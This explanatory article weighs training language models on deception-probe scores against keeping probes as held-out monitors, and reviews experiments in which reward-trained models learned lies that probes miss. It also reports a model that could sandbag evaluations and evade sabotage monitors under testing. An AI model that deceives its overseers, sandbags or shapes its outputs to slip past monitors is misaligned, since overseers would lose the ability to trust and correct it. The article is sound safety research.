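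Evasion that is rare at first can still become common with enough training. Suppose every unflagged reply earns 1 point from the probe, and that honest replies earn 0.6 on the task while lies earn 0.9. An honest reply then totals 1.6 and a missed lie 1.9. At first, honesty grows faster in absolute terms because it is much more common. Over a long enough run, though, lies that the probe misses should become more common than honest replies unless something else prevents it. The March post's argument is therefore stronger for short training runs than for long ones. Prasad and colleagues found that their model learned to correct errors more easily than to evade the probe, but they acknowledge that more optimisation could change this.

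Training also explores replies that the probe was never tested on. Prasad and colleagues ran a milder search without changing the model's weights. For each error, they sampled 256 attempted corrections from the original Gemma model, took a majority vote on whether to correct or withdraw the claim, and kept the attempt that the probe scored highest. The success rate kept rising up to 256 attempts, where it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma rated its own attempts in writing. The activations therefore contained useful information that the written ratings left out. The continued rise is encouraging, because a badly flawed probe might have picked worse attempts as their number grew. But all the attempts came from the original model, and training can make a model write things that the original almost never would.

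### How robust a probe needs to be

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that a probe doesn't need to withstand every possible attack. If the model has an acceptable way to do well on a task without breaking the probe, breaking it only needs to be harder than switching to that alternative. The probe has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well.

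According to the post, such methods should work best when the training data fit more than one lesson. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn to write bad code only in that setting, or to behave badly everywhere (emergent misalignment). Because both lessons fit the data, even a fairly weak signal might steer the model towards the narrower one.

Goodfire gives an example of the opposite situation. A model trains on maths solutions written in pirate language, and the developer removes the directions for pirate speech from each update. Every example still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. The same could happen with deception. If human raters consistently prefer flattering falsehoods, a probe that penalises lying works against the rest of the training. A small penalty is enough when honest answers are already rewarded about as much as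 lies.

In July 2026, a LessWrong contributor argued that training on a probe is bad in proportion to how fragile the probed features are compared with the misbehaviour. The features' fragility depends on how far the model can disguise them without harming its own thinking, and the misbehaviour's robustness depends on how strongly the rest of training favours it. The contributor would not trust a linear probe to stop a model from resisting shutdown if the model does so because staying on helps it achieve its other goals. They consider it much more promising to remove an inessential habit early in training, with a tool that captures the deep structure of the model's thinking. They also doubt that most people who train on probes have good reason to think the probed features are more robust than the misbehaviour.

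A probe's AUROC is much less informative for training than for monitoring. An AUROC of 0.99 on existing replies shows that lies and honest answers currently look different to the probe, but not how much the model would have to change to make them look alike.

### Readable and relied upon

If a model never uses the information that a probe reads, it can change that information without performing worse. The causal tests on LLaMA-2 suggest that the model does use something along its truth direction, but they are not evidence that changing it would hurt performance much. The model might be able to store the same information elsewhere and adjust its later layers to read it there.

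A probe may stop working even if the model still needs the concept it was trained to detect. In an exchange with Byrnes, a commenter suggests that people's sense of what others feel is hard to corrupt because they need it in so many parts of life. Byrnes replies that the concept can remain accurate and useful while becoming invisible to the system that reads it. Similarly, a model could still represent honesty precisely, because it needs to in order to follow conversations, while the probe's score no longer tracks that representation. For training, it therefore matters whether the model relies on the particular feature the probe measures, and not only on the broader concept.

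Byrnes's own design tries to protect that connection. He compares it with compassion in people, who can feel good just from believing that a distant friend is happy. On his account, part of the brain's reward depends on reading its own beliefs, much as a probe reads activations. The brain stores these beliefs separately from desires, which score possible plans as good or bad. Beliefs improve by predicting what will happen, while rewards change only the desires, so the reward doesn't directly distort beliefs or push them to become unreadable. Under this design, clearer concepts should make training work better, because prediction keeps them accurate and the reward can't directly change them.

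In a language model, the same weights store both knowledge and behavioral tendencies. One commenter proposes gradient routing, which limits the weights that a given update can change, so that rewards from a probe would change only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has separate weights for desires, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable.

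In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes wrote that if a plan to deceive without triggering the probe arises by chance, the reward will make the system repeat it. The system could also reach such a plan gradually if partial evasion earns partial reward. Byrnes still thinks his design is much less obviously doomed than training a language model this way, because the reward can't directly create the evasive plan in the system's beliefs.

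Retraining the probe during training is another way to make evasion harder. A model can evade a fixed probe by moving information across that probe's decision boundary, but a new probe may still find it. *It Is Reasonable* suggests that retraining a probe every 100 steps or so would probably make the method both more effective and more dangerous. The danger is that the model may learn representations that no simple probe can read. With a fixed probe, the model has to defeat only that one, and researchers can probably train another afterwards.

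### Whether size favours honesty

The case for training on better probes holds only if larger models are both easier to probe and more reliant on the features that probes detect. The evidence for greater reliance is weak. In LLaMA-2, the difference-of-means truth direction had about the same causal effect at 13B as at 70B.

Larger models may also have more ways to keep information while avoiding a probe. *Caught in the Act* found many separate deception directions in its larger models, so a model could change the one that a probe reads and keep the rest. The extra directions would help researchers train a new probe afterwards, but they make it less likely that any single direction is hard to change. Goodfire argues that big networks are especially prone to learn everything in their training data, whether developers want it or not. If some of the data reward deception, a larger model might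 learn it more thoroughly.

Greater capability can also make honesty easier. A stronger model can solve a hard programming task that a weak model may only be able to pass by tampering with the tests, so a small penalty could be enough to keep the stronger model from cheating. But this advantage disappears on tasks that even the stronger model can't do honestly, or where the scoring rewards a false answer over a true one.

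The March post says that its reasoning probably fails against a superintelligence that deliberately works out how to defeat the probe, but that developers could still push the method much further than current techniques. It asks readers how they would beat a brain scanner that detects their lies with 99.9% accuracy, even lies they barely recognise themselves. That would be hard to do on purpose, but training can reinforce evasion that arises by accident. One of the questions Goodfire says it still needs to answer is how the effectiveness of its methods changes as models grow larger and more capable.

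## The case for keeping better probes out of training

A developer who trains a model on a probe's score loses an independent way to check the result. Opponents of such training think this loss usually outweighs the benefit. They also have reason to think the loss grows as probes improve.

### Mowshowitz's rule

The best-known version of this position is Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). It says developers should train a model only on its output, never on the method that produced the output or on what interpretability techniques, such as running a probe or reading the chain of thought, find out about that method. Developers depend on these techniques to discover misbehaviour. If they train on them, he argues, the model learns to defeat them, and developers can no longer see what the model is doing where they most need to.

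The idea predates Mowshowitz's post, which includes a 2022 passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts rewards both having fewer bad thoughts and having ones that are harder to detect.

Mowshowitz was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which found that penalising "bad thoughts" in a model's written reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the model hide its intent. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a forum post that reviews the debate, cites evidence that models can also learn to evade a probe while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect.

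One objection to the rule is that ordinary training has the same flaw. When human raters reward replies that look honest, they also reward any lies they fail to notice. *Don't you mean "the most conditionally forbidden technique?"*, a reply to Mowshowitz, acknowledges that this reasoning could also count against training on human feedback, but would still allow training on interpretability as long as nobody trains the model for greater capability afterwards. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth is stricter and opposes training even against detectors of bad outputs.

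Mowshowitz's rule removes the direct pressure on a monitor, but some indirect pressure remains. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only on outputs can still make a model's written reasoning less revealing.

### A held-out test of alignment

Machine learning researchers test a finished model on examples kept out of training, because a model can do well on familiar examples without having learned anything general. Many safety researchers hope interpretability can provide a similar test of alignment. Goodfire points to a discussion of this plan in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He thinks many of the risks of AI would be much easier to address if people could interpret the models.

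Goodfire's plans to guide training with interpretability tools drew criticism in early 2026. One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* objected to Goodfire selling such methods to leading AI companies, if that was its plan, because "we need interpretability tools to be our held-out test set for alignment". Neel Nanda, who wrote the post, replied that he would be surprised if that was the plan. Goodfire calls the conflict between using these tools for training and for testing "a real tension" and suggests using a different set for each.

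Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, gave a reason for treating internals differently from behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning that led to it, and then the activations behind that reasoning. If the developer trains on the activations and the signs of misbehaviour disappear, there is nothing further back to check to tell whether the model has improved or its activations have stopped revealing the problem. This partly answers Nanda's argument that there is no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals.

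Schoen also worries about the burden of proof. He expects AI companies to use any method that seems to fix a problem unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily test for that. But he thinks that to condemn a method, critics would need to show more than a broken probe. They would also need to show that the training had failed at its purpose or that the probe was important.

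Nanda doubts that existing tools meet that standard. He says he doesn't trust any current lie detector, and that researchers haven't shown that model internals matter for much beyond detecting misuse. He also notes that "internals" covers many tools, so training that breaks a linear probe might leave others working. His doubts are reasonable for today's deception probes but become less persuasive as probes improve.

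The risk also depends on what the training is for. Nanda sees little danger in using a model's internals to teach it a tidier coding style, for example, because that is unlikely to affect how well researchers can audit it for deception. He thinks training against cheating on tasks is riskier because it might damage their ability to detect deception in general.

### Why a better probe costs more to use up

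The downside of training on a probe depends on the probe's accuracy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a newly trained model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and a probe that was not used in training catches 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 such models, the probe misses 10 of the 100 deceptive ones and passes 855 of the 900 honest ones. A model that the probe does not flag therefore has a 10 in 865 chance of being deceptive, or about 1.2%.

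Now suppose that after the developer trains on the probe, it raises no alarm for 80% of deceptive models and 95% of honest ones. The absence of an alarm is then only weak evidence of honesty. To leave the same 1.2% risk of deception when the probe raises no alarm, training must cut the initial chance of deception from 10% to about 1.4%.

Training on a probe has to reduce deception much more when the probe is better. If a probe kept out of training catches 99% of deceptive models, a model it doesn't flag has only about a 0.12% chance of being deceptive. To match that, training on the probe must cut the chance that the model is deceptive, before the probe is checked, to about 0.14%.

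The calculation is simpler in odds, the chance that a model is deceptive divided by the chance that it isn't. By Bayes' rule:

odds after silence = odds before × (share of deceptive models passed / share of honest models passed)

Let *m* be the share of deceptive models that the untouched probe passes, and *s* the share that it passes after training. If the share of honest models passed stays the same, it cancels out when the two policies are compared:

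required odds = original odds × *m* / *s*

When *m* is 10% and *s* is 80%, training must reduce the odds of deception by a factor of 8. If *m* drops to 1% and *s* stays the same, the factor rises to 80. The table gives the required chance of deception for several values of *s*.

| Deceptive models passed after training on the probe | Required chance if the untouched probe misses 10% | Required chance if the untouched probe misses 1% |
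|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 2.7% | 0.28% |
| 80% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

In the top row, training hasn't damaged the weaker probe, so the developer loses nothing by training on it. If the better probe ended up with the same miss rate, that would be a serious loss.

A better probe may also give a better training signal, as supporters of training can argue. But in this example, training on a probe with a tenth of the misses has to produce about a tenth as many deceptive models to break even, and high accuracy before training doesn't guarantee that.

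### What the example takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the probe worked in the first place. Existing probes were much worse at detecting lies that models had been trained to tell than lies they had been prompted to tell. If a probe catches only 5% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, a negative result lowers the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to just 9.6%. Keeping such a probe out of training preserves very little useful evidence, and a developer who believes it catches 90% of deceptive models will be far too confident in a negative result.

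The figures in the example also describe whole models, but most published results describe single replies. At a 1% false positive rate, an honest model that writes 1,000 replies will trigger about ten false alarms. A silent result would therefore have to mean something like "no more alarms than a model known to be honest triggers". Checking more replies helps if the probe misses lies at random, but not if the model tells one kind of lie that the probe never catches.

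Another assumption is that researchers can't train a fresh probe afterwards. If they could build one that worked as well on the new model as the old probe did on the original, training would not have reduced their ability to detect deception. A fresh probe that caught 60% of deceptive models (the row in the table where 40% pass) would still recover part of the loss.

Even an excellent probe doesn't make models honest if it is kept out of training. If 90% of newly trained models were deceptive, a probe that caught 90% of them would flag about four models in five, and nearly half of those it passed would be deceptive. The case for keeping probes out of training is therefore strongest when other methods already produce honest models most of the time.

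### When the probe raises an alarm

The example so far covers only cases where the probe doesn't flag the model. In the original version, the probe flags 90 deceptive models and 45 honest ones, so two thirds of the flagged models are deceptive. The developer then has to decide what to do with a flagged model.

When a probe flags a model, the developer can discard the model and try a different training method. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts an example from Matt MacDermott that compares this with training on the test. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. If the developer penalises failure during training, nearly every misaligned model learns to pass, so a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being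 aligned. If the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and tries another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

MacDermott's result depends on each attempt being a separate draw from the list, but the attempts may share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something in the developer's approach makes every model deceptive, and otherwise every model is honest. As before, the probe catches 90% of deceptive models and falsely flags 5% of honest ones, and its errors are independent between attempts. If the first model triggers an alarm and the second doesn't, the second still has a 17% chance of being deceptive. If the first two trigger alarms and the third doesn't, the third has a 79% chance. A developer who looked only at the last test would estimate 1.2% in either case.

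Retraining a model until a probe stops flagging it selects for models that pass the probe, even if the probe's score never enters the loss or the reward. Mowshowitz argues that any use of a monitor's findings that affects this model or another one applies some of the pressure that keeping the monitor out of training is meant to avoid. He quotes OpenAI researchers who raise a similar concern about fixing the tasks in which a monitor catches cheating. If developers fix only the loopholes it can find, they may push the model towards those the monitor misses, though the researchers had not found evidence of this.

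But the amount of selection varies widely. Choosing one of eight finished models by their probe scores uses at most three bits of information, because three yes-or-no answers can identify one item out of eight. Reinforcement learning can use a score for each of millions of replies. If developers had to avoid all selection, they could never act on an alarm, and the probe would be useless as a monitor. A more practical rule would keep scores out of training, allow occasional decisions about whole models, and require developers to report every failed attempt.

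*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests responses between discarding a model and penalising whatever the monitor flags. For example, a developer could work out what general principle the model violated and train it on that principle, which might teach better behaviour with less pressure to hide bad behaviour. The post recommends against deploying a model caught scheming, but acknowledges that some companies might do so anyway, particularly if they thought delay was dangerous.

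### If written reasoning becomes less dependable

Developers currently rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, which is much easier to understand than its activations. This check depends on the model writing down what matters. OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassurance.

Newer evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on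 sabotage tasks. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it does so unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside unrelated text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That comparison is harder to interpret if the flags depended on reading the models' reasoning, because a model that reveals less there could receive fewer flags without behaving better.

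OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Its overview doesn't mention probes, but they are an obvious candidate, and a probe kept out of training becomes more valuable as other checks get worse. Suppose the developer in the invented example has both the 90% probe and an equally accurate monitor of written reasoning, and that their errors are independent. If neither flags anything, the risk of deception is about 0.12%, compared with 1.2% with the reasoning monitor alone.

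If the reasoning monitor worsens and catches only half of deceptive models, the risk rises to 0.6% with the probe and 5.5% without it. The probe then removes almost five percentage points of risk, up from about one. The benefit would be smaller if the same models tended to evade both monitors.

### Whether anyone would act on the alarm

A held-out probe reduces risk only if people respond to it. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that they may not. It considers a deception probe whose score rises when researchers give the model a fake opportunity to escape. The score might alarm a specialist, but Redwood doubts it would persuade decision-makers to take an expensive step such as withdrawing the model if nobody can point to something harmful the model has done. Redwood expects the same difficulty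 even for a method with very strong theoretical and experimental support.

Overriding alarms would undermine much of the benefit of a better probe. In the original example, if the developer deployed every model that passed and half of those that triggered an alarm, about 5.9% of the deployed models would be deceptive, compared with 1.2% if the developer acted on every alarm. Replacing the probe, which catches 90% of deceptive models, with one that catches 99% would lower the figure only to 5.4%, because most of the remaining risk comes from the alarms that the developer overrides.

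Redwood still sees several uses for evidence from a model's internals. A probe could help researchers find a situation in which the model does something plainly harmful, which could persuade others. Researchers would have to avoid searching too aggressively, because enough pressure might make any model look misaligned. If a model had already tried to sabotage some research, its internals could help establish whether it did so deliberately. Employees who trusted the probe could also take modest precautions, even if their company's leaders weren't convinced.

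Redwood also suggests using detectors to develop better ways of preventing misalignment, possibly by training against them, and says more robust detectors would be more useful for this. Its position is therefore only a partial objection to Mowshowitz's. If an alarm would not change a company's decision, keeping the probe in reserve protects less, and the case for using it in training becomes somewhat stronger. Companies could strengthen the case for keeping probes out of training by agreeing in advance on how they will respond to an alarm. Redwood mentions well-enforced commitments of this kind, and even a legally binding contract that an alarm would trigger.

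## Experiments that trained models on probe scores

A drop in probe alarms after training on the probe isn't enough to show that a model's disposition has changed, because the model may have learned to evade the probe. Better evidence would be honesty in new situations. For example, a model trained to be honest about company scandals should also be honest about its own mistakes in a coding task. Measures that played no part in the training, such as ratings by human readers or a different kind of detector, should also show that the model lies less. The honesty should last when no probe is present and nothing the model writes can affect its training.

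The result also has to be better than a baseline. A model that lies in 10% of its replies after training has improved only if it lied more often before, and the probe helped only if the model would have lied more often after the same training without it.

### One method, honest and evasive models

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a shortcut they expect developers to take, which they call Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). The developer runs a probe on every reply, sends the flagged ones to an expert reviewer and leaves the rest to cheap reviewers. Experts can spot lies but are expensive, while cheap reviewers may prefer a pleasing lie to an awkward truth. The probe affects only the labels and is never used directly in the loss or the reward.

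DolusChat, the dataset built to test the method, has about 65,000 examples. Each gives an AI assistant background information that includes something embarrassing, and a question that touches on it. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply admits the problem and the deceptive one denies it.

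Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For most of the rest, they simulated the reviewers with a points system. A truthful reply gets 1 point, a lie that the probe misses gets 2, and a lie that it flags gets −1. The points determine how often the simulated reviewer prefers the lie:

P(lie preferred) = e^(lie's points) / (e^(lie's points) + e^(truth's points))

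A missed lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie does so 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for flagged lies, but that doesn't match their points.)

They then trained Llama on these labels in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the labelled pairs alone. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares eight of Llama's own replies to each question. A reward model, trained to score replies as the reviewers would, scores each one.

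The table shows three of the resulting models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama lied in about 22% of its replies. After GRPO training with a weak probe, models lied more than 85% of the time, while those trained with a probe that caught over 90% of lies were mostly honest. The same method can therefore make a model more honest or much less honest. The change between the two was abrupt, and Cundy and Gleave give the turning point as a detection rate of about 60% in one part of their paper and 75% in another. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of replies at realistic detection rates.

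Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. DPO trains a model on only one truthful and one deceptive reply to each question, which makes it hard for the model to learn what separates a missed lie from a flagged one. With GRPO, the model can try many wordings and learn which ones the reward model scores highly. The probe never scored those new replies during training, but the reward model had learned from the labels which lies tend to get through. A model can therefore still learn which lies the probe misses when the probe is used only for labelling, if the developer then trains a reward model on the labels.

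When Cundy and Gleave trained a better reward model, using the exact points instead of the noisy preferences, GRPO needed a more sensitive probe to produce honest models. They expect larger reward models to learn more from each example, so the probe sensitivity needed could also increase with scale.

The outcome also depended on how far training let the model move from its starting point. GRPO subtracts a penalty from the reward:

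total = reward − *β* × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how much the model's word choices differ from a reference model's, and *β* sets the size of the penalty on that difference. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies and a *β* below 0.05, around 90% of replies were undetected lies. As *β* increased, the share of lies fell towards zero. The probe was equally sensitive at every *β*, so the model was honest at high *β* largely because the penalty kept it close to a reference model that rarely lied. With a probe that caught about 90% of lies, *β* mattered much less.

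### From 1B to 405B parameters

Cundy and Gleave compared GRPO on models with 1B, 3B and 8B parameters and found no clear effect of size. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), extends the test to five Llama 3 models from 1B to 405B and six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. The main version works as follows:

1. The researchers train a linear probe on about 3,200 labelled DolusChat replies, using the middle layer of the original model. They set its threshold to catch a chosen share of lies, from about 60% to 99%.
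2. They use the probe and the same points system to label about 55,000 pairs of replies.
3. They train the model to imitate the preferred reply in each pair, which produces the reference model.
4. They train a copy of the original model to predict the labels. This copy is the reward model.
5. They use reinforcement learning to train the reference model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

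A fixed *β* lets models of different sizes change by different amounts, so the researchers kept adjusting it to hold the KL divergence near 0.15 in every run. Without this step, a larger model might have seemed more honest only because it had changed less. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' replies to 200 new DolusChat questions.

With a probe that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected lies made up 34% of replies from the 1B Llama and 14% from the 405B Llama. The decline with size was clear whenever the probe caught at least 80% of lies, even without the 405B results. At lower detection rates, the decline was only marginally significant and depended on the 405B model, which the researchers trained only once at each rate. Qwen models showed a similar decline at detection rates of 90% and 99%, but no significant trend at 70% or below.

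Hollinsworth and colleagues count a lie as undetected if the probe scores it below 0.999, whatever threshold they used for labelling. In Cundy and Gleave's study, that cutoff caught only about 80% of lies. Some of the 14% of replies counted as undetected lies might well have triggered the more sensitive threshold used in training, so the figure doesn't show how many replies were lies that would evade a detector that catches 99% of lies.

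The larger model also gave deceptive replies to most questions after training with a weak probe. In a version of the experiment that used replies written by the models themselves, the 70B Llama gave deceptive replies to 78% of questions after training with a probe that caught 60% of lies. The 8B Llama gave deceptive replies to 84% of questions after training with a probe that caught 64%.

### Whether better probes caused the fall

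Better probes in larger models probably don't explain the drop from 34% to 14%. The experiment held the share of lies caught constant across model sizes, and the probes were already excellent on the smallest models. Their AUROC was above 0.98 at every size, and in Cundy and Gleave's earlier measurements it rose only from 0.981 at 1B to 0.995 at 70B.

If two probes catch the same share of lies, the better one wrongly flags fewer honest replies. In the main experiment, fewer false flags save money on expert reviewers but don't change the points, because a truthful reply earns 1 whether or not the probe flags it. Since the better probe misses just as many lies, the rise in AUROC could have affected training only by changing which lies the probe missed.

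Results from detectors trained on other datasets support this reading. These detectors flagged many more honest replies than the DolusChat detectors did, but the models trained with them ended up about as honest, particularly at high detection rates. If overall accuracy had driven the result, these models should have been noticeably less honest.

The reward models don't explain the fall either. When the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models preferred undetected lies to honest replies more strongly, which on its own should have made the larger trained models less honest. When the probe caught more than 80%, this preference showed no significant trend with size.

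Hollinsworth and colleagues instead point to the models' behavior before any of this training, when the smallest models gave deceptive replies around 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Small models often invent details that aren't in the background information, and the judge counts an unsupported statement as deceptive if the reply is written to make the reader believe it. Some of the improvement with size is therefore probably due to fewer mistakes rather than a weaker tendency to lie.

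To separate the possible causes, the researchers used a regression to predict how often a trained model told undetected lies from how strongly its reward model preferred such lies and how often its reference model told them. Both predictors were associated with more undetected lies, and their effects did not differ significantly in 12 of 14 groups of runs. The researchers conclude that larger models are more honest after training because their reference models lie less, which outweighs the reward models' growing preference for lies. They acknowledge that the evidence is observational, since model size could influence all three measurements.

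With probes that caught at least 90% of lies, reinforcement learning still brought the larger models' undetected lies below the level of their reference models. At the largest size, the difference between 20% and 14% would be a modest gain even if training had caused all of it. For a rate of 14% on 200 questions, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way.

The design also obscures the main way a better probe could help. Developers can tolerate only a limited number of false positives. A better probe catches more lies for the same number of false positives, and a higher detection rate did make the trained models more honest at every size. A fairer test of whether better probes improve training would fix the false positive rate, let the detection rate rise with model size, and compare the results with models trained without a probe. Neither study includes that last comparison.

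### Lies missed at random and lies always missed

The points system gives a simple way to see when lying pays. Suppose a model receives the points directly. If the probe misses lies at random, the average payment for a lie is

average for a lie = TPR × (−1) + (1 − TPR) × 2 = 2 − 3 × TPR

An honest response gets a reward of 1, and a lie gets less than that on average once the probe's true positive rate (TPR) exceeds one third. If the probe catches 99% of lies, the average reward for a lie is −0.97.

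Suppose that 99% of the lies in the test data are denials, which the probe always catches, and 1% are omissions, which it never catches. Its average TPR is still 99%, but an omission always gets a reward of 2. A model that switches to omissions gets twice the reward of an honest one, and the probe's TPR on that model's lies drops to zero. A high average TPR doesn't rule this out. For honesty to get the highest expected reward, the probe has to catch more than a third of each kind of lie that the model can learn to tell.

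The one-third threshold depends on the size of the rewards. If a missed lie pays *U*, the truth pays *T* and a caught lie pays *C*, lying stops paying when

TPR > (*U* − *T*) / (*U* − *C*)

If the reward for a lie the probe missed were 10 points instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 82%. A probe that discourages lying for a small reward may therefore be too weak when the reward is much larger.

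The results from Cundy and Gleave suggest that their probe's misses were not random. If they were, lies would earn an average reward of only 0.29 at a TPR of 57%, much less than the truth. Allowing for the random preferences in the labels barely changes this, since lies would then win most comparisons only at a TPR below 38%. Yet the model trained with that probe lied in 93% of its replies, so training had evidently produced lies that the probe was more likely to miss.

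Their manual checks give examples of such lies. The researchers used a question about whether anyone had independently verified a company's environmental claims. The probe scored a plain false "yes" above 0.9999 and caught the same lie in Russian and in verse. But when the researchers wrote a lie using words common in honest DolusChat replies, such as "unfortunately", the score fell to 0.07. A trained model's lie about publicly available company reports scored 0.0006.

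In a possibly related result from Hollinsworth and colleagues, nearly all replies from their smallest Qwen model began with "Unfortunately". Many of these replies were truthful, so the word wasn't necessarily a sign of evasion. The model seems to have learned to sound like someone giving bad news because that earned a high reward.

Most of the deceptive replies collected from Llama came from prompts that told it to deceive, but some appeared without any such instruction. The probes detected almost all of the instructed lies but few of the others.

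| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed lies among all deceptive test replies | 271 of 2,979 | 122 of 2,928 |
| Uninstructed lies flagged | 9% | 2% |
| Average points for an uninstructed lie, if paid directly | 1.73 | 1.94 |

At 70B, a probe that caught every instructed lie but only 2% of the uninstructed ones would still have an overall true positive rate of about 96%. The larger model's probe also flagged a smaller share of the uninstructed lies, but two models are too few to show a trend. The labels are debatable too, because some of the supposed lies reveal the embarrassing fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply does. In one, the assistant admits that explosives passed through its checkpoint undetected, as it does in the truthful version. The researchers therefore don't treat the gap as strong evidence that the probe is broken.

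Even when a probe's misses are systematic, a high detection rate may help because it leaves the reward model fewer examples from which to learn the pattern. Among 55,000 lies, a probe that catches 60% misses 22,000, while one that catches 99% misses 550. A high detection rate doesn't remove the incentive to find the pattern, and it could help less if a larger reward model needs fewer examples to learn it.

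Random checks by experts avoid the problem, because every reply is equally likely to be checked. Cundy and Gleave calculated what would happen if a developer gave the experts the same number of replies, chosen at random instead of by the probe. In their main experiment, half of the replies are lies and the experts see about 45% of all replies. The paper reports an average reward of −0.29 for a lie under random checks, but its formula gives 0.64. Both values are lower than the reward for honesty. The probe has an advantage when lies are rarer. In a case where 10% of replies are lies and the experts see 15% of all replies, lying earns more reward than honesty under random checks but not with the probe, provided that the model doesn't learn to evade the probe.

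A developer could combine the two by also sending some unflagged replies to experts. With the points above, the experts would have to check more than a third of the unflagged replies to keep the model from benefiting from a blind spot. A larger penalty would reduce that share. If the model lost 98 points for a caught lie, checking just over 1% would be enough, at least when the model receives the points directly.

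### Probes trained on other data

A developer often has no labelled lies from the target task and has to train the probe on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried two datasets for this. MASK contains 1,000 examples in which a system prompt pressures the model to lie, and TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple statements, half of them false. They then used the probes to label DolusChat.

The team's summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives the share of honest replies that each probe wrongly flagged when it caught 90% of lies.

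| Probe's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not reported |

Suppose a developer has 100,000 replies, of which 1,000 are lies. Each Llama probe would catch 900 of the lies. The experts would also review about 300 honest replies with the DolusChat probe, about 3,700 with the MASK probe and about 13,900 with the TrueFalseFacts probe. With Qwen and MASK, they would review at least 42,600 honest replies, which removes most of the reason for using a probe.

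These comparisons also depend on the developer setting the threshold correctly. To confirm that a probe catches 90% of lies on a new task, the developer needs labelled lies from that task, which the developer doesn't have.

A similar problem arose when the researchers trained the probe on replies written in advance by other models but fine-tuned the 8B Llama on its own replies. At high detection rates, the probe flagged more than half of the honest replies. Adding the Llama's own replies to the probe's training data largely fixed this.

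SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper version of the method, penalises every flagged reply without asking an expert, so honest replies flagged by mistake are penalised too. With a badly matched MASK probe that flagged about half of the honest replies, the 8B Llama still ended up about as honest as it did with expert review. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest this may be because plainly honest replies get a higher average reward than borderline ones, but they didn't test this. However, Cundy and Gleave had seen one model become much more deceptive in a similar setup at a 95% detection rate, so it is still uncertain whether the method is safe when false alarms are common.

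### Whether the models became more honest

Neither study tested its trained models in new situations. The test questions were new, but both they and the training questions came from DolusChat. Moving a probe from MASK to DolusChat tests whether the probe works on different data, but not whether the trained model stays honest in different situations. A model could learn to disclose the one embarrassing item in its instructions and still lie about its own errors, abilities or aims.

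Independent measures give better evidence. GPT-4o judged the replies from their text and was not used in the labelling. Its judgments agreed with human labels 91% of the time in the earlier study and 86% in the later one. It could therefore detect models that had learned to evade the probe, as it did in the Cundy and Gleave experiments.

But a judge can miss cases too. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their instructions for GPT-4o with the earlier study's simpler ones, using replies from the 8B Llama at three stages. For this comparison, they trained the Llama with a probe that caught 70% of lies.

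| Stage | Deceptive replies, simpler instructions | Deceptive replies, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5% | 30% |
| After imitating preferred replies | 39% | 47% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74% |

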